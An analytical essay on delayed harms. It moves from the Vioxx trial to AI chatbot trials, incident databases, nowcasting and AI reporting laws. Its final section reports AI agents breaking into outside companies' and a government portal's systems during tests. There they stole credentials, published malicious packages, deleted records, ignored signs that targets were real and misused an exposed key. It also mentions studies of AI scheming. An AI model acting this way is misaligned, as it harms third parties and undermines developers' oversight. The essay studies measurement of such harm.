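Without the placebo group, the record would have shown 46 events among people in late middle age, more than a third of whom had a history of high blood pressure. At the placebo rate, about 24 of those events would have happened without the drug. Nobody could have worked out that number from the 46 cases alone, or identified which patients the drug had harmed.

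Earlier trials also had control groups, but most were short. One analysis pooled 23 of them, with more than 28,000 patients and 14,000 patient-years, and found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. The analysis covered over twice as many patient-years as APPROVe, but only about six months per patient. In another trial, patients on a double dose of rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. Researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from rofecoxib causing heart attacks and how much from naproxen preventing them, because the trial compared the two drugs only with each other.

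The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told the US Senate that a few hundred patients followed for six weeks are enough to test relief from arthritis pain, rofecoxib's intended benefit, but that detecting effects on heart attacks and strokes often takes thousands of patients and several years. At the rates in the APPROVe trial, 300 people taking rofecoxib for six weeks would have about 0.5 clotting events in total, compared with about 0.3 for 300 people on placebo. A trial of that size could not reliably detect the difference.

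Pooling short trials with longer ones can hide a delayed harm. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* warns that studies lasting a few months cannot detect an increased risk of cancer, and that including them dilutes the estimate. If three quarters of the expected cases come from trials too short to show any effect, a drug that doubles the long-term risk will appear to raise it by only 25 percent. The article also cautions against assuming too long a latency, because the timing of a harm is often unknown.

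### The claim about the first 18 months

Bresalier and colleagues also divided the trial into two halves:

| Period | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | Rates per 100 patient-years | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.33 and 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 1.71 and 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.50 and 0.78 | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

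The Vioxx trial's researchers reported that the increased risk "became apparent after 18 months of treatment" and that the two groups had similar rates until then. The timing mattered a great deal to Merck, which was facing thousands of lawsuits. The company argued in court that short-term use had been safe, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006).

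The claim relied partly on a statistical test of whether the drug's relative effect changed over time. In the standard model, the ratio of the two groups' hazard rates at time t is

e^(β + γ × g(t))

where β sets the size of the effect, γ measures how it changes and g(t) is some function of time. If γ is zero, the drug multiplies the risk by the same amount throughout. The trial's plan specified the logarithm of time for g(t), but the published analysis used time itself. The choice changes how much weight the early months carry. On a logarithmic scale, the step from month 1 to month 6 is as long as the step from month 6 to month 36.

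The published test gave a P value of 0.01, which seemed to confirm that the effect changed. With the logarithm, the value was 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that removed the statements that risk had increased only after 18 months. *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces the correction.

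The new P value of 0.07 means that if the drug's relative effect were constant, a trial would still show at least this much change about 7 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the effect changed, and no evidence that it was constant. Many people read too much into the new result. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* reported that the correction showed that the risk was elevated throughout treatment. Merck made the opposite error. A month before the journal's correction, Merck (2006) announced the mistake but said it did not alter the finding of a risk beginning after 18 months. The company kept to that position after the correction.

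### No difference seen yet, and no risk yet

The journal asked its statistical consultant, Stephen Lagakos, to examine the question, and he published his analysis as *Time-to-Event Analyses for Long-Term Treatments* (2006). According to Physician's First Watch (2006), he concluded that the data could not show that a course shorter than 18 months was safe. The trial's numbers support his conclusion.

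The first 18 months had only 42 events, too few to rule out a doubling of risk from the first day, as the confidence interval for the relative risk runs up to 2.15. If rofecoxib had multiplied the risk by 1.92 throughout, the chance of a statistically significant difference by then would have been only about 44 percent. In absolute terms, the upper limit of the interval is 0.94 extra events per 100 patient-years, or 9,400 a year among a million users.

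The difference between the two halves also comes more from the placebo group than from the rofecoxib group. The rate on rofecoxib rose by 29 percent, while the rate on placebo fell by two thirds. If the placebo rate had stayed at its average of 0.78, the relative risks would have been about 1.7 and 2.2 instead of 1.18 and 4.45. If the true placebo rate was constant, a fall at least that steep would happen by chance in only about one in 90 trials. But the investigators chose the 18-month dividing point after seeing the results, which makes a large difference more likely.

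The first analysis also left out some events, because it counted only those that happened during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. By the end of the trial, 32 percent of patients on rofecoxib had stopped early, compared with 25 percent on placebo. High blood pressure was the reason for 25 of those on rofecoxib and 7 of those on placebo. People whose blood pressure had risen may have been at higher risk of a heart attack, and the analysis left out most of the events they had after stopping. This is another example of censoring, and it can hide patients whom a drug has harmed. HealthDay reported that when two of the investigators included later events, the risk seemed to start rising after four to six months, though there were too few events for statistical significance.

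Even perfect data on the first 18 months would have left a gap. Consider two ways in which a drug might produce identical results in both groups until month 18 and extra heart attacks afterwards:

- Only long use is dangerous. The drug does nothing harmful until someone has taken it for 18 months, so a patient who stops at month 17 is safe.
- Every month of use does damage that takes 18 months to cause a heart attack. A patient who stops at month 17 has 17 months of damage still to come.

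The two explanations predict the same curves for people who keep taking the drug and different ones only for people who stop. To show that 17 months of treatment was safe, a trial would have needed a group that took rofecoxib for 17 months, stopped, and was then followed long enough for any delayed harm to appear. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, drew a similar distinction when he told CBS News that heart attacks and strokes became more frequent after 18 months but that the actual harm had happened much earlier.

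APPROVe's investigators followed patients after treatment ended, obtaining at least a year of further observation for 84 percent of them. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from certain causes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79 that did not change substantially over time. In the year after treatment, the rofecoxib group still had more events, but not significantly more. The investigators called the data compatible with an early increase in risk that lasts for a year after treatment ends. Doctors in Oxford and Rome went further in an editorial described in 6abc's *Vioxx risk lingers after stopping drug*, saying they saw no "latent period" before the danger began.

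So the 18-month delay may never have existed. If it did not, the mistake was to assume that the harm began late because it was detected late. That mistake would have favoured the same conclusion, that people could safely take the drug for a while.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* compared patients taking the drug with past users, as a regulator could have done each year after its launch. In data on individual British patients, the relative rate of heart attacks and similar events was 1.48 after two years on the market (95 percent interval 0.95–2.32) and 1.46 after three (1.18–1.81). The estimated risk hardly changed, but it took three years for the interval to narrow enough, as more people used the drug, for the result to be statistically significant.

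### People who use AI for weeks or months

Researchers have begun to run trials of AI chatbots, but so far they have followed participants only for weeks. In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

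*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) summarises the updated report as finding no significant effect from any of these assigned differences. People who used the chatbot more did tend to have worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomised how much people used it, and someone who is already lonely may well talk to a chatbot more.

All nine groups in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could compare voice with text but not chatbot use with no use. The equivalent in APPROVe would have been to give every patient rofecoxib and vary the shape of the tablet. The null result therefore does not rule out a harm common to all nine groups, since such a harm would leave no difference between them.

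Four weeks is also a short time for a problem like dependence to develop. Suppose that one user in ten becomes dependent within a year. At a constant hazard rate, about eight of the 981 participants would have become dependent by the end of the trial. If cumulative hazard instead grew with the cube of time, as in the Weibull model with k equal to 3, the expected number would be 0.05. The trial would then almost certainly have ended without a case, even though about 98 participants would be dependent by the end of the year.

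A 2026 trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did find an effect, and in less time. It studied sycophantic AI, meaning a chatbot that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. The paper's title gives the main result: *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Li and colleagues report that after three weeks of repeated use, the chatbot had affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social lives. They add that the result applies to the response styles and the population in the trial.

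Short follow-up matters less here, because an effect that appears within three weeks is informative even if others take longer. The trial does not show whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or disappears as people get used to the chatbot, or whether it fades when they stop using it.

Benefits can also appear early. *AI companions reduce loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) followed people for a week and found that they felt momentarily less lonely after using an AI companion. This could be true even if a year of use made the same people lonelier, just as rofecoxib relieved pain within weeks. A company that compares benefits and harms over a week or a month will tend to count most of the quick benefits and miss the slow harms.

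### Doctors who get used to AI

Loss of skill is easier to measure than dependence, because many professions already keep performance records. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres still performed some examinations without it, so the researchers could see how well the doctors did on their own.

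They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent after it. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex.

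This study compared results before and after AI was introduced, without a control group of centres that did not use AI over the same period. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried because of the heavier workload, or the patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. A group of similar hospitals without AI would have helped to separate these explanations, so the missing control group is at least as serious a weakness as the short follow-up.

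Three months may be enough to detect a loss of skill, but the harm to patients comes much later. An adenoma usually takes years to become a cancer, if it ever does. A large American study by Corley and colleagues in 2014 found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3 percent lower risk of colorectal cancer after the examination. If that relationship held in Poland, a lasting fall of six points would mean about 20 percent more such cancers. Hardly any of them would have appeared by the end of the Polish study, and patients whose doctors missed an adenoma would at first look the same as patients who never had one.

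The follow-up in these studies can be set against the harms that people might use them to judge:

| Study | Follow-up | What researchers measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresalier and colleagues | Up to 3 years | Heart attacks, strokes and other clots | Risk after a short course |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Loneliness, dependence, problematic use | Dependence after months or years |
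| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Advice seeking, satisfaction with social life | Whether the effect lasts or grows |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 3 months before and 3 after | Adenomas found without AI | Lasting loss of skill, later cancers |

### A proposal to state follow-up periods

Li and colleagues argued in October 2026 that AI providers that make safety claims should say how long they followed users. They are concerned with harms that build up through repeated use, such as growing reliance on a chatbot that keeps confirming a user's suspicions about other people. Each answer might pass a safety check even though the conversations as a whole leave the user worse off. Incident databases are poorly suited to such harms because there may be no single event to report. Li and colleagues call overlooking these harms "trajectory neglect". One form is concluding that a system is safe for sustained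 use because testers found no unacceptable answer in a sample.

Li and colleagues propose that providers state which outputs and patterns of interaction they have tested, on which people, with which settings and for how long. A product meant for companionship or regular personal advice would also need evidence about sustained use. Simulated users could help testers explore how a chatbot behaves over many sessions, but claims about dependence or distress would need evidence from real people. Providers would not have to rule out every possible long-term harm before release.

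They regard cost and delay as the main objection, because long studies are expensive and waiting for them may keep useful systems from people who would benefit. They reply that the evidence should be in proportion to the product's role and the ways it could plausibly cause harm. A tool for one isolated task would need much less evidence than a permanent personal adviser, and companies could try reversible safeguards while better evidence accumulated.

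Randomized trials should be affordable, particularly for companies that already test new features on randomly chosen users. They could withhold a feature such as long-term memory from some people and compare the two groups. Delayed harm is harder to study because the comparison lasts only as long as the company withholds the feature, which it may not want to do for a year if users like it. The models would also change during the study. At OpenAI's pace in the autumn of 2026, a one-year study would span about five releases, and by the end most participants' experience would be with models that had not existed at the start.

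Stating a follow-up period would not solve that, but it would take little effort and require no delay. It would show that a claim about a year of companionship rests on four weeks of data. But APPROVe suggests that one number would not be enough. A company could truthfully have described it as a three-year trial, yet only 727 of the 1,287 people assigned to rofecoxib were still under observation for clotting events at month 36. Providers would need to report how many people were observed at each stage, why others had left, and whether people who stopped using the product were still followed.

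## What AI incident databases record and miss

Hardly anyone follows the users of an AI product for years, so most public evidence of harm from everyday use comes from incident databases, which consist largely of news stories. A database can show that a kind of harm has happened. To judge how common it is, an analyst also needs to know how much people use the system and how many harms go unrecorded. If harm is delayed, the analyst must also allow for harm that has not happened yet.

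### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on the public to submit news articles and other reports, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories and clusters them by event. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly have done so (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

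*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. It merged duplicates and dropped stories from the OECD monitor in which no harm occurred or AI played no part. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and 6 September 2026, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases.

This total depends heavily on what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a long-running episode, including any later lawsuits, as a single incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a single entry in the AI Incident Database can stand for hundreds of separate harms. They add that news-based databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent chronic or widespread harms.

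The records also contain little information about causes and dates. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and reasoning, which investigators need to work out why it failed. Allmendinger and colleagues were able to compare 1,901 of the incidents with the securities filings of a company involved, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. The records gave the date when the harm began for only 1,036 of the 1,901. For the other 865, the researchers had to use the date under which the database listed the incident, which may be later. Neither date shows when the people affected first used the system, so analysts cannot calculate latency from it.

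### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and journalists report a tenth of the harms. The system causes 100 harms, and the database gains 10 incidents. The next year, use triples, each use is half as likely to cause harm, and growing public interest doubles the share of harms that journalists report. The system now causes 150 harms, and the database gains 30 incidents. The annual count of incidents has tripled even though each use is safer.

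Some researchers try to allow for changes in reporting. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched posts on X for transcripts in which AI systems appeared to scheme (covertly pursue goals their users or developers did not intend) or behave in related ways. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. If reporting grew in line with discussion, a rise of about 2.9-fold remains to be explained. AI systems may have misbehaved more often per task, or people may have given them more tasks.

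### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the amount of chatbot use from the harm per use for one danger. They estimated how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
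| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm rose, but harm per use fell by almost half. The database would have been misleading about both, because its entries rose sixfold and the 12 for 2025 included safety tests and general warnings as well as individual cases.

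The estimates rely mainly on figures from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's published test results that about 60 percent of ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They applied these percentages to all the main chatbots, although ChatGPT's share of users was falling and other companies had not published comparable data.

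They estimated a 59 percent probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, and a 10 percent probability that both had risen. They could not classify the remaining 32 percent. These figures allow for error by a factor of two in each estimate of harm and 1.5 in each estimate of use.

Comparing whole years also hides a sharp change within 2025. By these figures, about 243 million Americans used chatbots each week in December. That implies roughly 1.6 million relevant conversations that month, of which 8 percent, or about 130,000, had a harmful response, compared with a monthly average of 200,000 in 2024. Total harm may therefore have been higher in 2025 than in 2024, even though monthly harm had fallen below the 2024 average by December.

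This method works because the outcome it counts, a harmful response, happens during the conversation. Suppose instead that one conversation in 100 led to a harm exactly one year later. The 4 million conversations of 2024 would cause 40,000 harms in 2025. Dividing those by the 12 million conversations of 2025 gives one harm per 300 conversations, a third of the true rate. If use then stopped growing, the apparent rate would triple in 2026, even though the chatbots had not changed. For delayed harm, an analyst has to divide by effective exposure, which gives recent conversations little or no weight.

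### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

California offers a rare chance to compare a news-based record with a compulsory one. Companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025.

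The database never held more than four incidents for any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions in a month. The two monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, so one accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

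Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They did this separately for the two records, using the number of incidents and its recent trend. The phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore

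(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

The researchers say the comparison covered 85 months, but the dates they give span only 74. The database had no incidents in 46 of those months, although companies had reported at least one collision in every month.

Journalists' choices about what to cover probably explain much of the difference. In October 2023 the self-driving car company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the database became more frequent over the next six months, as news coverage increased.

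The comparison does not show how many serious crashes the database misses. Companies had to report minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, but journalists would be much less likely to ignore a death. The two sources also differed in scope, since the database included events outside California, Tesla cars under human supervision, and a navigation app that had sent drivers towards a wildfire.

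An incident database can include a serious crash without rating it as severe. Abraham and colleagues used a severity rating that classed none of the 75 incidents as "severe", although people had died in crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. The rating seems to measure an incident's national or regulatory importance rather than physical injury, so a search for "severe" incidents would have missed these deaths.

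Even with good mileage data, it was unclear whether the cars were becoming safer. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database gained 39 incidents while companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell slightly, but a fall this large could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.274). The calculation also included some incidents from outside California but not the miles driven there.

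Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) have no equivalent of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues instead counted the "stars" that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. After adjusting for these stars and for searches for the word "deepfake", they dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, a year before the number of incidents surged. Between February and September 2025 the database gained a record 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the stars had multiplied too. The researchers could not tell whether the risk had really fallen, since stars reflect interest in a tool rather than the number of fakes made with it.

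### Delays in reporting

The 75 vehicle incidents had a mean reporting delay of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to the delays, which allows for many short ones and a few very long ones. Its parameters are 2.84 and 2.59 on a natural logarithmic scale. If delays are in days, as elsewhere in their data, the median and 95th percentile are

e^2.84 ≈ 17 days

e^(2.84 + 1.645 × 2.59) ≈ 1,210 days, or 3.3 years

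A typical report arrives within three weeks, but one in 20 takes more than three years. These late reports make the mean delay ten times the median.

Deepfake incidents reach the database much faster. For those since 2021, the median delay was one day, the mean was 17 days, and 97.7 percent had arrived within four months. A deepfake that makes the news is often public as soon as someone posts it. But recent delays look shorter than they are, as they did in the early AIDS estimates, because the slowest cases are not yet in the data. For deepfake incidents before 2019, delays of several years were common.

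### What nowcasting can correct

Epidemiologists use a method called nowcasting to estimate how many cases have occurred when some have not yet been reported. The analyst uses past reporting delays to find what share of incidents is usually on record after a given time, then divides the current count by that share. If a database holds six incidents from a certain month, and 60 percent of incidents are usually on record after this much time, the estimate is 6/0.6, or 10.

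The distribution that Abraham and colleagues fitted for vehicles gives these corrections:

| Time since the incident | Share on record | Multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 59% | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 88% | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 95% | 1.06 |

The researchers corrected only the latest six months, which they describe as the 95th percentile of the observed delays. On their fitted curve, that percentile is more than three years, so either the curve overestimates long delays or the window is too short. If the curve is right, 18 percent of incidents are still missing after six months, when the correction stops. For deepfakes, they corrected the latest four months and multiplied the most recent month's count by at most five. They capped the correction because very few reports from that month had arrived, and acknowledged that it would be too small if long delays were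 more common than they seemed.

Multiplying the count to correct for late reports does not work when the count is zero, and the database had no vehicle incidents for 73 of the 128 months. The rule of three can still give an upper bound on the expected number of incidents. If 59 percent are usually on record after a month and none has appeared, the 95 percent upper bound is 3/0.59, or about five.

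Nowcasting corrects for detection lag and reporting lag, which together make up the time between a harm and its appearance in the record. It does not correct for latency, the time between exposure and harm. Suppose a chatbot gains 1,000 new users a month and harms 1 percent of them, always 18 months after they start. After two years, 60 of the users who started in the first six months have been harmed. A perfect nowcast would count all 60, including those nobody has reported yet, but it would leave out the 180 later users who will be harmed over the next 18 months. Six months earlier, a perfect nowcast would have been zero, even though 180 existing users would go on to be harmed.

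To estimate those 180, an analyst would need the back-calculation method that epidemiologists used for AIDS, which combines dates of exposure with a separate estimate of latency. Databases made from news stories rarely include either. Abraham and colleagues warn against reading too much into an empty record. They define "no evidenced occurrence" to mean that no evidence was found, not that nothing occurred.

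### Harm that builds up without an event

Some harm never becomes a single newsworthy event. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied how rules for escalating incidents, or referring them for an international response, apply to such harm. They drew up eight criteria, including whether AI had caused the harm, how severe it was and whether it crossed borders, and applied them to ten documented cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither.

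The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but were harder to apply when many small harms added up. In one case, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but that the images together would rate 4 or 5. The case qualified only because one of the criteria let them assess incidents with a shared cause as a group.

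The criterion also limits grouping to a set time window. If harms with a common cause appear a few at a time over ten years, a one-year window would never contain enough of them. A longer window would help, but to choose one, analysts would need to know roughly how long the delay could be.

Another case concerned OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call such a situation a "standing condition", an ongoing harm with no clear beginning or end. It may be impossible to say whether any one user would have been harmed without the chatbot. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the harm the chatbot caused, because many people in any population of that size would have these symptoms anyway. Measuring the chatbot's contribution requires a comparison group, like the placebo group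 in the Vioxx trial.

Escalation rules work badly for harm that is always present, because a rule triggered by any harm stays triggered, while one that requires a distinct event is never triggered. Gomez and colleagues propose a method that banks use for fraud, which is to monitor losses and act when they exceed an agreed level. AI companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report unusual increases. At present, the figures are occasional and hard to compare. Anthropic, for instance, found that fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million Claude conversations might seriously undermine users' own judgement. Such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic's category differs from OpenAI's.

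This method could detect slow harm that incident databases miss, but that depends on the baseline. Suppose the share of users in distress rises by 2 percent a month, starting at 100 in every million. An alarm set for a 10 percent rise over the previous month would never go off, even though the share would double in about three years. The same alarm would go off in the fifth month if each month were compared with a fixed starting level. That level would also have to be measured before the harm began, and companies that begin measuring years after a product's release have missed the chance to do so.

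Companies' securities filings supply little of what the databases miss. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67 percent of incidents in which an AI system failed, erred or came under attack. They had done so for 2 percent of incidents involving harm to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. These harms affect the public at large, so they seldom give any one person grounds to sue.

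### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

New laws require some AI companies to report incidents, but these laws cover few systems and mostly concern harm that has already happened. The table draws on accounts by Mengesha and colleagues and by Gomez and colleagues, who reviewed the laws in spring 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or deploy them | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights |
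| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that provide them | A serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches or loss of control |

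Some of these duties do not apply yet. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties that apply now are mainly those in SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

Most of the triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, according to Gomez and colleagues, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft but have no way to see what the thieves do with the model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, which the developer must report even if nobody is harmed. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property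 damage, and has no rule for adding incidents together. Ten incidents that each seriously injured 40 people would therefore fall short of the casualty threshold. By contrast, EU rules require financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

The EU's deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from 2 to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. Such deadlines shorten only the reporting lag. The reports may not improve public databases, because companies send them to the authorities and none of these laws requires publication.

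Among EU rules, those on monitoring after release come closest to long-term follow-up. Article 72 of the AI Act requires such monitoring for high-risk systems, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar commitment for models with systemic risk. Companies must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, but Mengesha and colleagues found that neither document specifies a method. Neither they nor Gomez and colleagues describe a duty under any of the three laws to follow the same users or deployments for a set number of years. A company could therefore meet every reporting deadline without recording when people started using its system, how many later stopped, or what happened to them afterwards.

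## AI incidents and software flaws discovered long after they occurred

The time limit for reporting an incident starts only when a company knows something has gone wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned weeks or months afterwards that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests and training. The companies and the press have since published most of the dates, so anyone can check what an analyst would have concluded shortly before the discoveries.

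### The intrusions of 2026

| Intrusion | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | August | Date not published | September |
| Three breaches by other Claude models (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Three breaches by Gemini (Google) | May | By late July | Date not published | 18 September |
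| Medicare statistics portal in Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face found the attack itself | 16 July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three breaches that the company found in July. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems and then used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

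Anthropic later corrected this account. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the January breach. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company also changed its explanation. In July it had mainly blamed a faulty test set-up, which gave internet access to models that believed they were in a simulation. After closer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. Its new summary adds that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July report did not mention.

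Gemini entered protected systems at three companies. Google says that the model stopped each time after detecting that it had reached a real company, and that it caused no harm (Eastern Eye, *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). The public learned of the breaches from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Google confirmed in September (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*). Google said it had seen no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

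The Medicare case has the most complete timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to follow the case day by day. An experimental OpenAI model was researching spending on medicines when it broke into the portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to email the agency responsible. It wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) dates the prime minister's public announcement to 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

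OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. In its later public statement of 28 September, partly reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. It still reported no access to individual patient records. An incident can thus enter the record late and at first look milder than it was.

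### The public record on 30 June 2026

By 30 June 2026, an early Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, at least one of the three later Claude breaches had occurred, Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and OpenAI's model had been inside the Medicare portal. An analyst reading the public record that day would have found none of these incidents. As far as the published dates show, the developers did not know about them either.

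OpenAI did know about some less serious misconduct. On 25 May it discovered that a model had found an exposed access key and used it without permission, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It published that case with five others on 16 September, 114 days later. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company conceded its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Its new policy prioritizes new mechanisms and surprising findings. This is sensible for researchers, but it means the number of published cases doesn't measure how often models misbehave.

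Suppose the analyst wanted to know how capable an agent must be before it starts breaking into outside systems during tests. A simple inference from the absence of known cases would have put that level above Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Less than three months later, the public record showed that all three had broken into outside systems during tests, beginning with an early version of the oldest of the three.

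A statistical bound would have failed too. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. If someone had applied the rule of three to those runs before the review, when no breach was on record, the 95 percent upper bound would have been

3 / 141,006 ≈ 1 in 47,000

The review found breaches in six runs, a rate of one in 23,500, which is twice the supposed upper bound. Until someone searched the runs, almost no breach had a realistic chance of being recorded. F was therefore close to zero for every run, and the effective exposure was too small to support a meaningful bound.

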